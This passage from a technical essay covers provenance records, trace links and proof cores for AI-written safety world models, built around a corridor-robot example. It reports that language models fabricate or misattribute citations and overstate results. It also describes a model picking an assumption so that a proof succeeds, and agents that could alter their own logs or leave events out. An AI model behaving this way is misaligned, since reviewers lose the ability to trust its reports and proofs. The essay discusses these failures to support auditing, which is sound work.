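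The row for H4 is empty because the model contains no load that could fall. Both derivations of the claim are still correct, and all six assumptions could have perfect provenance records, but the robot could still drop a load and break somebody's foot. The omission is visible in the matrix because somebody wrote down the hazard without first looking at what the model contained.

A row may be empty for a good reason. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. The claim here concerns collisions, and the makers may have dealt with parcels separately by fitting a raised edge around the load tray. In that case the row should contain the decision, the reason and a name, because a blank could equally mean that nobody checked.

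The column for c is empty because nobody listed "the robot drives too fast" as a hazard, although one of the derivations relies on the speed limit. An assumption linked to no hazard can therefore point to a gap in the hazard list. It can also be a leftover that no proof uses, or an assumption that a language model added without any basis in the description it was given.

The types of link matter for more specific questions. With the interlock left out, the only assumption linked to H1 is b, which a language model wrote without a source, and the only one linked to H3 is a, which comes from a test dataset. An auditor who follows the links from hazard to component and from component to source can see that H1 needs attention before H3. The auditor also needs links from component to claim, since without them they might spend time on an assumption that no proof uses.

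Many requirements tools mark a link as "suspect" when somebody edits the artefact at either end. If new trials lower the braking figure in the test dataset from 2.0 to 1.5 m/s², the link between the dataset and *a* becomes suspect. An engineer changes *a* to match, which makes its links to H3 and the claim suspect too. She recalculates the stopping distance as 0.24 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.72 m, finds it is still below 1.0 m, reruns the proof and clears the flags.

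A link is marked suspect only when someone edits an item it connects. If builders cut a new doorway into the corridor wall, b may become false, but its text and record stay the same, so no flag appears until somebody revises H1 or the site description.

### Traces in certification and safety arguments

In aviation, traces are part of certification. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, calls for tracing in both directions between system requirements, two levels of software requirements, source code and tests. Tracing backward helps catch code that isn't needed to meet any requirement. DO-333, the standard's supplement on formal methods, allows formal analysis to replace some testing and calls for developers to justify the assumptions behind the analysis. On a plain reading, "a language model filled in the gap" would not count as a justification for b. The traces in DO-178C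 cover the software, but b describes a corridor, so a world-model project would have to extend the practice to the environment.

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which connects a main claim to narrower claims and finally to evidence. In GSN, an oval marked with an A represents an assumption, and a small diamond below a claim shows that its supporting argument is still undeveloped. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a machine-readable format from the standards body OMG, gives each claim a status, such as *assumed*, *needsSupport* or *defeated*. More recent versions of GSN can also show a counter-argument that defeats a claim.

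The choice between *assumed* and *needsSupport* matters for AI-written components. An author who declares a claim *assumed* has chosen to take it as true without further argument. Nobody made that choice about b, so its status should be *needsSupport* until somebody measures the corridor and tests the scanner. It should change to *defeated* if a doorway is found to open 0.6 m from the robot's path. If a tool imported every premise of a proof into the assurance case as *assumed*, it would make a language model's guess look like an engineering decision. None of these values records where a claim came from, so a provenance record is still needed.

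Keeping the argument consistent with the models takes separate work. *ACCESS Assurance Case Centric Engineering of Safety critical Systems* organises development around the assurance case, together with safety analyses and models of the system's architecture and behaviour. It automates parts of managing and evaluating the case. Its detailed example is an autonomous underwater vehicle, and the reported results for efficiency, coverage and scalability are promising. They support the view that linking components to claims is practical in conventional engineering. For an AI-written world model, deciding whether each link is right is harder than creating it.

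### What a wrong link does

The best evidence that links help comes from studies of ordinary software. In a controlled experiment by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed, developers completed real maintenance tasks faster and more correctly when they had trace links. Patrick Rempel and Mäder later compared open-source projects and found lower defect rates where the links were more complete. The experiment is stronger evidence that links cause the improvement, because in the open-source projects, careful teams may both keep better links and write better code. Neither study tested whether links help people judge assumptions about the world.

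Those benefits depend on somebody creating the links, which is tedious. A language model can propose them by comparing the text of each hazard with the text of each component. Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of correct links that are proposed. Suppose a world model should have 100 links, and the language model proposes 90, of which 72 are correct. Its precision is 72/90, or 80 per cent, because 18 of its proposed links are wrong. Its recall is 72/100, or 72 per cent, because it missed 28 correct links.

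In a search for omissions, the 18 wrong links are more dangerous than the missed ones, because a wrong link can fill a row that should be empty. A missed link makes a hazard look less well covered than it is, so somebody wastes an hour investigating it. H4 and b both mention the robot and somebody close to it, so a tool that relies on similar wording might well link them. The hazard of falling parcels would then seem to have a component, a reviewer would count all four hazards as covered, nobody would have a reason to look at H4 again, and the assurance case would contain a false claim of complete coverage.

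Missed links do more harm when something changes. If the braking figure a isn't linked to the test dataset, nobody is alerted when the dataset is corrected, and the proof continues to rely on the old figure. Wrong links between components and sources make an invented number look like a cited one. A single accuracy score for a tool doesn't distinguish between these errors. A cautious project would store machine-generated links as proposals and count a hazard as covered only after somebody has confirmed the link.

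Part of that confirmation can be mechanical. If b limits H1, weakening b should allow the hazard to cause harm in the model. With the interlock left out, lowering b from 1.0 m to 0.5 m makes a collision possible, because the robot needs 0.60 m to stop. No change to b can make a parcel fall, so the link between H4 and b fails the test. The test does not check whether b is true, but it catches links that rest only on similar wording. It works only if the hazard can occur in the model.

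### Hazards as variables in a causal model

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026), by researchers at the University of York, proposes a type of formal world model that includes hazards and their causes. It builds on structural causal models, in which each variable either comes from outside the model or has an equation that computes it from its direct causes, usually with a term for random influences.

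The corridor robot can serve as a small example. Let W be the state of the floor (dry or wet), A the deceleration, V the speed and D the stopping distance. A depends on W, and is 2.0 m/s² on a dry floor and, say, 0.9 on a wet one. D follows from the stopping-distance formula:

D = 0.2V + V²/(2A)

The model now represents hazard H3 as the value "wet" of a variable, and the hazard's path to harm runs from W to A to D. Software can read that path from the equations, so nobody has to enter the link in a separate table. At 1.2 m/s on a wet floor, D is 0.24 + 0.80 = 1.04 m, which is more than the 1.0 m available.

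An engineer can also use a causal model to answer questions that a purely predictive one may get wrong. Suppose the cleaners wet the floor only at night, when the robot drives at 0.6 m/s. Its stopping distance on the wet floor is 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32 m, compared with 0.60 m on a dry floor by day. A model that learned only the correlation would associate wet floors with shorter stops. A safety engineer needs to know what happens if somebody spills water during the day, and can find out with a causal model by setting W to "wet" and leaving the speed at 1.2 m/s. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, uses poor visibility and collisions to make the same distinction. She adds that operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies often remain outside current world models, which learn to predict without representing them explicitly.

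Zou and colleagues combine symbolic constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in one model, and state that this allows traceable hazard analysis and a systematic way to pass requirements on. Their only support is a set of worked examples from autonomous driving, which concentrate on analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements. They call the method independent of any domain, but driving examples cannot establish that. They also present the model as a basis for verifying probabilistic guarantees and for monitoring a system while it runs, which is weaker than claiming to have done either. A convincing test would give one group of analysts the causal model and another an ordinary hazard table, and count the omissions each group found. The origin of each equation would still need to be recorded separately.

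*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of both the environment and the system, partly because they permit more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete and consistent. However, the requirements can be shown to be complete only relative to the variables in the model. An analyst can check that every path to a collision has a requirement that blocks it, but if the model leaves out the load, it has no path to a falling parcel, and the check will not reveal that a requirement for that hazard is missing.

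### Hazards that nobody listed

Every method so far needs somebody to think of the hazard. If H4 had not been on the list, the matrix would have had three full rows and no sign of a problem. Systematic hazard analysis makes such omissions less likely. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an analyst considers how each command in a control system could be dangerous if it is not given when needed, is given when it should not be, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon or lasts too long. For the robot's brake command, the second case leads the analyst to consider the robot braking hard for no reason, which would make the parcel slide off. An engineer who thought only about collisions could easily have missed this hazard.

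*Structural causal modeling and STPA for the risk analysis*, by Riccardi, Compare and colleagues, uses STPA to identify hazardous scenarios for a hydrogen-powered rail system and a structural causal model to help analyse their risks. This approach also suits AI-written world models, provided that the list of scenarios does not come from the run that wrote the model. If a language model produces both in the same run, it may omit the same thing from each, and the matrix linking them will still look complete.

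Even a systematic analysis covers only what its authors decided to include. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, and that if they draw it too narrowly, they never address some risks. They also usually consider harm from intended use and leave out deliberate misuse. In the corridor, an analysis of intended use would probably not include a worker who tapes over the interlock's door sensor to save time, although that would make e false, and the derivation that needs no distances could no longer be used.

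*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that calibration, which adjusts a model's stated probabilities to match how often things happen, cannot by itself make up for missing variables, omitted relations or a wrong structure. It proposes that a system also check while it runs whether current evidence still supports the critical assumptions and, if not, revise its model, gather more data, hand the decision over or refrain from acting. For example, a delivery robot with a scale under its load tray could stop when the weight suddenly dropped, even if nobody had worked out why a parcel might fall, though somebody would still have had to decide to measure the weight.

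## Capturing the origin while an AI system writes the model

Provenance records and trace links are only useful if they are filled in. A language model can write hundreds of components in an afternoon, and nobody is likely to document them all by hand afterwards. A project can have the modelling tool log what the AI system does, have the AI system report its own sources, or have somebody reconstruct the origin later.

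| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The instructions, files, tool calls and responses that pass through the tool | A dated record of what each step had available and what it produced | It misses anything outside the tool's view, and a source that was available may not support the component |
| Self-report | A request for the source of each component | A citation or an explanation in words | The citation may be invented, may not support the component, or may name something the AI system never used |
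| Reconstruction | The finished component and some candidate sources | The likeliest source, with some uncertainty | The true source may not be among the candidates, and a match may be a coincidence |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, which are language models that run programs, search and use other tools. They call a link in a provenance record "instrumented" if the software around the agent produced it, "declared" if the agent reported it, and "inferred" if a person or another model worked it out afterwards. They consider declared links the weakest.

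One record often combines logged events, the language model's output and an engineer's judgment. For assumption d in the corridor model, the robot's reaction time, a log can show that the language model opened the datasheet. The reference to page 4 may come from the language model's output, and engineer B may later judge that the page supports the figure. Each field therefore needs a note of how the project obtained it, or readers will trust the page number as much as the log entry.

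### Logging the agent's work

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV model to AI agents. It adds types for AI agents, tool runs and language model calls. Each call links to its prompt, its response and details of the language model, such as its name, provider and temperature (which controls how much its output varies). All of these are ordinary PROV activities, entities and agents, so they fit into one graph with the data and the non-AI steps around them.

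Capturing this takes little extra programming. A developer adds a one-line marker to each tool's code so that the software records the tool's inputs and outputs at every run. The developer also calls the language model through a wrapper that saves the prompt and the response. If the corridor project had worked this way, an auditor could search the saved prompt for assumption b (nobody first appears closer than 1.0 m) before entering "none found" as its source.

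Their test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several control options, a routine scores them, and an agent using the language model GPT-4o picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so a single error can spread through a print of thousands of layers. A user can trace a suspicious decision at layer 2 back to the prompt and response behind it, or forward to the later decisions it influenced. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It consists of example queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live link to the sensors was still under development. It does not measure how often the queries find the true cause of an error.

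PROV-AGENT is also mainly for systems that work through prompts and responses. The review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) points out that other learned components may have no prompts to log. One example is a numerical surrogate, a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation. If a surrogate supplied the braking figure, the record would need the surrogate's training data and version instead of prompts.

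A log is weaker evidence if the agent can write to it. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant in which a part of the application separate from the agent writes the log. For each action, it adds a line with the tool, its inputs, the time, the language model and the files read or written, with a hash of each file's contents. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. However, it runs commands with the researcher's permissions, and the log is a plain-text file in the project folder, so a command could presumably alter it.

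The application also labels each link between an action and a file by how certain it is. A link is "observed" if the tool named the file, or if comparing the folder before and after a command shows the change. It becomes "inferred" if a neighbouring action could have made the same change. If the agent only asserted the link, it is "declared", and the application never upgrades it.

Brueckner and colleagues list what their log misses. It does not record software library versions or random seeds, so it lacks some of the information needed to repeat a step. It does not cover work on remote computers, and it misses changes to a file if the file's size and modification time stay the same. It also does not show what a command did internally, which matters a good deal for world models. If an agent writes a script that generates 500 transition probabilities, the log shows that the script ran and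 changed the model file, but not where any one probability came from. A modelling tool could avoid this by requiring a separate logged call for each new component.

### Asking the AI system for its sources

Even a complete log does not explain why a component is justified. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) criticizes both PROV records and agent logs for showing what a system ran but not which evidence supports which claim. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) adds that a document an agent retrieved is not necessarily the one that governed its decision. If the language model opened three revisions of the datasheet before writing 0.2 seconds, the log lists all three without showing which one the value came from.

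One remedy is to ask the language model which passage it used. This takes little extra work, and the answer can narrow forty pages down to one line. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's reasoning cannot in general be faithfully reconstructed from its stored computational state, which is a reason to record the reasoning as the agent works. But Wang and colleagues point out that written reasoning is itself only output. It may cite a passage the model did not use, or omit something the model did use.

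A self-report is therefore most useful as a lead to check. The instructions can require an exact quote with its document and page, and can allow "no source" as an answer. Software can then search the document for the quote. The citation is wrong if the quote is missing, but even if it is there, a person or an independent tool still has to decide whether it supports the component.

### Reconstructing the origin afterwards

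Sometimes there is neither a log nor a self-report, for instance when a project takes over a world model from another team. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts methods that embed a marker beforehand with methods that infer the source from the finished output. Inference needs no change to the language model and works on existing material, but its conclusions are only probabilistic.

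The simplest way to look for an assumption's origin is to search for similar text. This works for a distinctive sentence, but "1.0 m" appears in many documents about robots and corridors. A better test is to remove a candidate source and run the language model again. If it writes 0.2 seconds in all twenty runs with the datasheet, but anything from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in twenty runs without it, the datasheet evidently influences the figure. If it writes 1.0 m just as often without the site description as with it, the distance probably did not come from that description.

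The test requires repeated runs because the language model's output may vary, and it requires the same version of the language model, which the provider may have withdrawn. It also measures whether a passage influenced the output, not whether the passage supports it. For example, the words "narrow corridor" in the site description might lead the language model to write 1.0 m instead of 1.5 m, although they don't specify a distance.

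### Which lines an AI system wrote

Many formal world models are programs, so tools for attributing code can record part of a model's origin. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published the open specification *Agent Trace* (2026) in January as version 0.1.0 and requested comments. A record lists ranges of lines in a file and labels each range *human*, *ai*, *mixed* or *unknown*. It can also name the language model and link to the conversation that produced the lines.

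A reader can find the origin of a line by using version control to find the revision that last changed it, then opening that revision's trace record and finding the range that contains the line. For `const double min_distance = 1.0;` in the corridor model, this could lead to the conversation in which engineer A told the language model to fill in missing parameters. An auditor would learn far more from that instruction than from the label *ai*.

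The specification has some support. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a blog post by another developer of coding agents, names Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the specification's backers. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a short review published in April by a technology consultancy, put it in the category "Assess" and reported early interest from teams. Among the tools now available, *agent-trace CLI* follows the specification and attributes lines only by deterministic rules. *agentdiff* saves the agent, the language model, an excerpt of the prompt and the line ranges with each change, and signs the record.

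By design, Agent Trace doesn't cover the quality of AI contributions or the training data behind them. It also doesn't specify how tools should handle a rebase, which rewrites part of a project's history. Tools should still attribute code written by an agent's script to the agent, but each tool has to find its own way to detect that code.

A line can also hold several components, so a modelling project should put each component on its own line. The project still needs the separate source field, because Agent Trace would label both b and d *ai*.

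### ARIA's plans for storing models

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme wants to build version histories and proof checking into the store that holds the model. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme's thesis (May 2026), the programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". AI then advanced faster than expected, and the programme moved £18 million from training machine-learning systems to tools for formal modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers also came to look less likely, so the programme now puts more weight on making society resilient. Its planned open-source toolkit would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work, which people could steer and audit.

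In the planned store, programs, specifications and proofs would be structured objects instead of text files. Software could then query or change part of a large world model directly, and a provenance record could be attached to a component instead of a line of text. Each agent would work on its own copy and could branch, backtrack and merge. If two changes conflicted, the store would identify the constraint they violated as well as the text that differed.

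The store would also keep branches and dead ends as provenance, along with the paths that succeeded. Suppose the language model first writes that nobody appears closer than 0.5 m. The robot needs 0.60 m to stop, so the proof by stopping distance fails. The language model changes the figure to 1.0 m and the proof succeeds. The finished file contains only 1.0 m, but the history suggests that the language model chose that number to make the proof succeed. Choosing an assumption this way is worse than an ordinary guess, and it is more likely when a proof tool sends its counterexamples back to the language model for repair, as in Delgrange's scheme.

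Another aim is for the database to accept some writes only with a proof, so that checking a proof and checking a database constraint become one operation. Any theorem in the store would then be true, as long as the proof checker and the axioms were right. Premises such as b would still go unchecked, but a similar rule could reject any without a provenance record.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore aims for tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and edge cases, and that let people see where particular choices and changes came from. It also aims for organisations to share verified work in a form that gives the recipient good reason to believe a proof applies to the system in question.

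The thesis presents the storage features as goals and the auditing tools as capabilities the programme would like to see developed. It reports no results for either. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. By May 2026 it had committed all its money for tools, but not all its money for applications.

### How a record becomes false

An AI system may cite a source that does not exist. Jake Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of its 176 citations, 35 (20 per cent) were fabricated. The share was 6 per cent for major depression, but close to 30 per cent for two less familiar disorders. Fabricated citations may also be common in world models, whose parameters often concern obscure equipment and places.

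A real citation may also fail to support the claim. In 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated method for checking this, and tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the language model, the cited sources failed to fully support 50 to 90 per cent of the answers. Web search makes it easier to cite a page that exists, but even with it, about 30 per cent of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported. In the corridor model, for example, a datasheet might give 200 milliseconds for the scanner alone, while d must cover both the scanner and the brake controller.

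These rates concern medicine and older language models, so they are not estimates for world models written today. Brueckner and colleagues have more recent figures on overclaiming, which includes much more than bad citations. It was the most common failure in their earlier benchmark of nine frontier models on real scientific requests, where AI judges found it in 31.4 per cent of assessments. A system that overstates its results may well overstate its sources too.

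Software can also lose a correct label. Suppose engineer A renames the variable on b's line and leaves the number alone. The version-control system now attributes the line to her. Agent Trace can store a hash of a range so that tools can recognise the code after it moves, but renaming the variable changes the hash. If nobody made a trace record for her edit, the correct label is *unknown*. A tool that treats every unlabelled line as human would credit her with choosing a distance she may never have considered. The label *mixed* would be accurate but would not show which part was hers. It would be better to record the edit as a new activity and keep the number's recorded origin until somebody changes the number.

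Copying causes a similar loss. If somebody pastes b into the model of a second corridor without its record, the new model doesn't show where the distance came from. A language model might also take the 1.0 m from the first corridor model and cite that model as the source. The cited model would exist and contain the number, and after several such copies readers could mistake the invented distance for an industry convention. An auditor has to trace the copies back to the first entry, and should treat five models that copied the same guess as a single guess.

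A record can also go out of date if a cited file changes. The K-Dense application compares hashes and marks each cited file as current, stale or unverified.

### What a signature proves

Some errors are deliberate, or somebody tries to hide them later. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. Each entry in the log gets a hash that depends on the entry's text and on the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

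Here eᵢ is the text of entry i and H is the hash function. If somebody alters the entry in which the language model generated 1.0 m, its hash and all later hashes change. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate these hashes, so careful operators regularly send the latest one to an independent party, such as a timestamping service. A digital signature adds evidence that the holder of a particular secret key approved the entry.

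The techniques are old and well tested. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals the complete record of an agent's run, traces hash chains for timestamping back to Haber and Stornetta. Wang and colleagues compared descriptions of agent-tracing systems and found none that reported signed or tamper-evident traces, but newer tools such as NovaFabric and agentdiff include signatures.

A signature and an independent timestamp can together show that the holder of a particular key had recorded a text by a given time, but not that the text is true. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly says that lodging hashes with an outside party supports a record's existence and integrity, but not its authorship, authorisation, truthfulness or correctness. A signed record that cites page 9 of an eight-page datasheet will pass every cryptographic check. If the key belongs to the logging software,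 the signature also does not show that any engineer read the entry.

The log may also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another tamper-evident log and states that completeness is not a goal, because the log can protect only the events that reach it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that signatures cannot fill this gap, because two runs can have identical signed entries even if the agent also did something unrecorded in one of them. Every signature and hash is valid in both runs, so an auditor cannot use them to tell which run took place. In the corridor model, the missing event could be the failed proof with 0.5 m.

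*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also cites a test with 28 deliberately introduced omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. The test was small and its errors were artificial, so it does not give a detection rate for ordinary use, but it suggests that a project should get an independent logger before spending much on cryptography.

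### Tracing "AI generation" into training data

A number that a language model generates without reading any document still depends on the model's training. The record of the number's origin normally can't name a training dataset, though that would be more informative than "AI generation" alone. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Tracing the Data Trail*. Training turns the data into the model's parameters, which contain no links back to their sources, and the major developers keep much of their training data secret.

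Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, try to build such links in during training. They give each dataset a tag and train the model on two versions of every example. One is the plain question and answer. The other has a special trigger before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimises a combined error:

L = L_std + βL_debug

L_std is the error on the plain examples, L_debug is the error on the tagged ones, and β sets how much the tagged ones count. After training, the model adds a tag to its answer if a developer puts the trigger before the question, and answers normally otherwise.

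Mo and colleagues trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on five datasets, including facts about fictitious authors, medical questions and common misconceptions. On held-out questions, the models gave the right tag 95.9 and 95.7 per cent of the time, averaged across the datasets. A separate small classifier, trained to recognise which dataset an answer came from, did slightly better, at 98.0 and 98.6 per cent. The built-in tags did better than the outside methods on multiple-choice versions of the questions, where each answer was a single letter and gave the outside methods almost nothing to match.

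Mo and colleagues take this, and a perfect score on reworded questions about the fictitious authors, as evidence that the models learned where their knowledge came from. But changing a question's format or wording doesn't change its topic. Each fictitious author exists in only one dataset, so a model could choose the right tag by recognising the topic, without tracing what caused its answer. Real training datasets overlap far more, and many of them could have contributed to a guess about corridors.

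The method also has limits that its developers acknowledge. It needs access to the training process, so it won't work on a finished model. Nobody knows yet whether it would work with millions of detailed, overlapping sources. Somebody could also train a model to give false tags, which would make invented information seem more credible.

A further difficulty for world models is that every question in the main experiments belonged to one or more tagged datasets, so the results do not show what such a model would do with a number that has no real source. If it always produced a tag, it would give b a false source, and "AI generation, none found" would be the more accurate record.

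## Finding which assumptions a proof uses

An assumption with a poor provenance record weakens a safety claim only if the claim's proof uses it. Suppose a language model adds another unsourced assumption to the corridor model, that the corridor is 40 metres long. Neither derivation of the claim uses the length, so the robot would be no less safe even if the guess were badly wrong.

Verification tools can often show which components a proof uses, because they have the proof. These methods come from hardware and software verification, and the main published test of them uses conventional engineering models, not world models written by AI systems.

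### Unsatisfiable cores

Many verifiers prove a claim by trying to refute it. They add the claim's negation to the assumptions and pass the set to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. If the formulas cannot all be true, the set is *unsatisfiable*, and the claim follows from the assumptions because there is no situation where they are true and the claim is false.

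An *unsatisfiable core* is a subset of those formulas that cannot all be true together. For the braking derivation, the solver would receive assumptions a to d, the corridor's 40-metre length, and the negated claim, which states that the robot needs more distance to stop than it has. Assumptions a, c and d imply that the robot stops within 0.60 m, and b puts the person at least 1.0 m away. These four assumptions contradict the negated claim, so together with it they form a core that doesn't include the corridor's length. The core is minimal, meaning that the contradiction disappears if any one formula is removed. Without a, for instance, the robot might brake at only 0.5 m/s², need 0.24 + 1.44 = 1.68 m to stop, and hit the person.

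To get a core, the verifier attaches a true-or-false variable, called an activation literal, to each assumption. The assumption applies only while its variable is true. When the solver finds a contradiction, it returns the variables involved, which identify the core. This core is often not minimal, but the verifier can shrink it with further queries.

### Inductive validity cores

A single query of this kind covers a fixed number of steps, but a safety claim usually has to hold for as long as the system runs. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) extended cores to such claims. In its models, an initial condition I describes the states the system can start in, and a transition relation T describes how one state can follow another. T is a list of separate constraints that must all hold. A safety property P holds if it is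 true in every state the system can reach, written (I, T) ⊢ P.

The simplest proof is by induction and has two parts:

I(s) ⇒ P(s)

P(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ P(s′)

A proof by induction must show that a property P holds at the start, and that if P holds in one state, it also holds in the next. The second part often fails because P alone gives too little information about the current state. The tool then adds facts that always hold, called invariants, or assumes that P has held for the last k steps instead of just one (k-induction).

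A subset S of the constraints in T is an *inductive validity core* if (I, S) ⊢ P, meaning that the constraints in S are enough to prove the property P. It is *minimal* if no proper subset of S is enough. For a world model, an inductive validity core is a derivation, and a minimal core is a derivation that fails if any assumption is removed.

Anything outside the core could take any value without affecting the proof. In an example from Ghassabani and colleagues, a small program combines its input with its previous output, takes the absolute value of the result and adds that to a running total. The total is never negative, however the program combines the two numbers, so the combining function is not in the minimal core. A tool that only tracked which equations feed into others would keep the function, because the total is calculated from it. Trace links based on such dependencies therefore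 include parts of the model that the claim doesn't rely on.

The definition covers the constraints in T but not the initial condition, I. An assumption about how the system starts, such as that the corridor is empty, would therefore never appear in a core if the modeller put it in I. The tool that Ghassabani and colleagues used avoids this problem by including starting values in the equations that make up T.

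### Removing one component at a time

The simplest way to find a minimal core is by brute force:

1. Start with all the constraints in T.
2. Remove one and try to prove the property again.
3. If the proof succeeds, leave the constraint out. If it fails, put the constraint back.
4. Repeat until every constraint has had one turn.

Each constraint needs to be removed and tested only once, because removing more constraints can't make any reachable state unreachable. If the proof fails without a constraint, it will still fail without it after others are removed.

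For the corridor robot, taking the six assumptions in the order a to f gives this result:

| Assumption removed | Assumptions left | Is the claim still provable? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: braking | b, c, d, e, f | Yes, from e and f | Leave a out |
| b: distance | c, d, e, f | Yes | Leave b out |
| c: speed | d, e, f | Yes | Leave c out |
| d: reaction time | e, f | Yes | Leave d out |
| e: interlock | f | No | Put e back |
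| f: stop after power cut | e | No | Put f back |

The minimal core is {e, f}. In the reverse order, the algorithm removes f first, and the claim can still be proved from the braking derivation. It then removes e too, but has to put back d, c, b and a, so the minimal core is now {a, b, c, d}.

The first assumption removed determines the result, because removing it breaks one of the two derivations and the algorithm must then keep the other intact. Of the 720 possible orders, the 480 that start with a, b, c or d leave {e, f}, and the 240 that start with e or f leave {a, b, c, d}. There is therefore no single answer to which assumptions the claim uses.

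This matters for b, the distance that a language model wrote without a source. A reader who sees only {e, f} would conclude that the claim uses no AI-supplied content. That is correct while the interlock works, but the reader would not learn that the claim rests on b if the interlock fails. Someone who sees only {a, b, c, d} would wrongly think the claim can't be proved without b. A project could even choose the order in its own favor, removing the AI-written components first so that they drop out whenever possible.

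Removing a single assumption from the full model and trying the proof again is an easy extra test of whether that assumption is indispensable. The corridor claim remains provable without any one of the six assumptions, so none of them is indispensable.

### Using the proof that already exists

Brute force requires a new proof attempt for every constraint, which is slow for a large model. No procedure can always decide whether a property holds, so an attempt might also run forever. A practical tool has to limit the time for each attempt and keep the constraint if time runs out, even if the proof doesn't need it.

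Ghassabani and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from the proof that the model checker has already found, which consists of the property, some invariants and a number of steps k. Their faster algorithm first finds the smallest k for which the induction still works, because the next stage takes much more computation when k is large. It then removes surplus invariants. It uses one solver core to find the invariants needed to prove the property, another to find those needed to prove these invariants, and so on until no new ones appear. Finally, it gives each constraint in T an activation literal, checks the remaining proof again and returns the constraints in the solver's core.

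The constraints the algorithm returns are always enough to prove the property, but they may not form a minimal core, because it does not look for other invariants that might need fewer constraints. Ghassabani and colleagues prove that determining whether a core is minimal is as hard as model checking. When they need a minimal core, they run the faster algorithm first and then apply brute force to the remaining constraints.

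### How well it works

The tests ran the algorithms in JKind, a model checker for Lustre, a language for describing systems that run in discrete steps. Of the 781 models, 700 came from an existing benchmark, and most of these were small, with 6 to 40 equations. The other 81 came from recent projects, including work on avionics and medical devices, and were much larger, with over 300 equations. The tests used the 476 models for which JKind could prove the stated property.

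The faster algorithm added an average of 17 per cent to the proving time with Z3, the fastest of the four solvers, and 52 per cent with Yices, JKind's default solver. Adding the brute-force stage raised the average overhead to about 3,200 per cent, and this combination exceeded the one-hour limit on 9 models, compared with 19 for brute force alone.

Ghassabani and colleagues compared the faster algorithm's cores with minimal ones in the cases where the combined method finished. The faster algorithm's cores were 21 per cent larger on average and 725 per cent larger in the worst case. An auditor working from an oversized core would waste time on AI-written components that it includes unnecessarily. Following dependencies between equations gave sets about five times as large as the faster algorithm's cores.

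A core can also supply the links from components to claims in a trace matrix. By 2016, AGREE, a tool suite for analysing system architectures, was using cores to generate traces between requirements, and a pilot project at the avionics company Rockwell Collins was using those traces. Ghassabani and colleagues expected these links to be more accurate than those produced by experts or text-matching tools, but had not yet compared them.

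Anyone using JKind on a world model would have to write the model with these cores in mind. JKind reports whole equations, so if one equation contains two assumptions, a core includes both or neither. If the user lists which variables to consider, JKind counts every unlisted equation as part of every core, so an AI-written component left off the list by mistake would always seem to be in use.

JKind also accepts only linear arithmetic, but the corridor's stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. A modeller could instead enter the worst-case distance, 0.60 m, as a single number. That number would combine the braking figure, speed limit and reaction time, which have different origins, and no core could list them separately.

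### When there are several minimal cores

To find out how much cores vary, Ghassabani and colleagues compared 13 runs on each model. Twelve used different combinations of solver and proof method, and one used brute force. They measured the difference between two cores A and B by their Jaccard distance:

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance between two cores is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no assumptions. The average distance was only 0.026, though it reached 0.878 for one model. The corridor's two cores share none of their six assumptions, so their distance is 1 − 0/6 = 1.

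None of the runs searched for alternative minimal cores, so the low average does not show that most models have only one. Ghassabani and colleagues suspect that different cores sometimes reflect fault tolerance in the system. The corridor robot fits that explanation, since it has both brakes and an interlock. Safety engineers add such backups deliberately, so several minimal cores may be more common in models for safety claims than in this benchmark.

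The 2016 paper left the search for all minimal cores to future work. Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek published an algorithm for it in 2017, and Jaroslav Bendík and colleagues published another in 2018. Such a search avoids testing every subset by keeping track of what earlier tests have settled.

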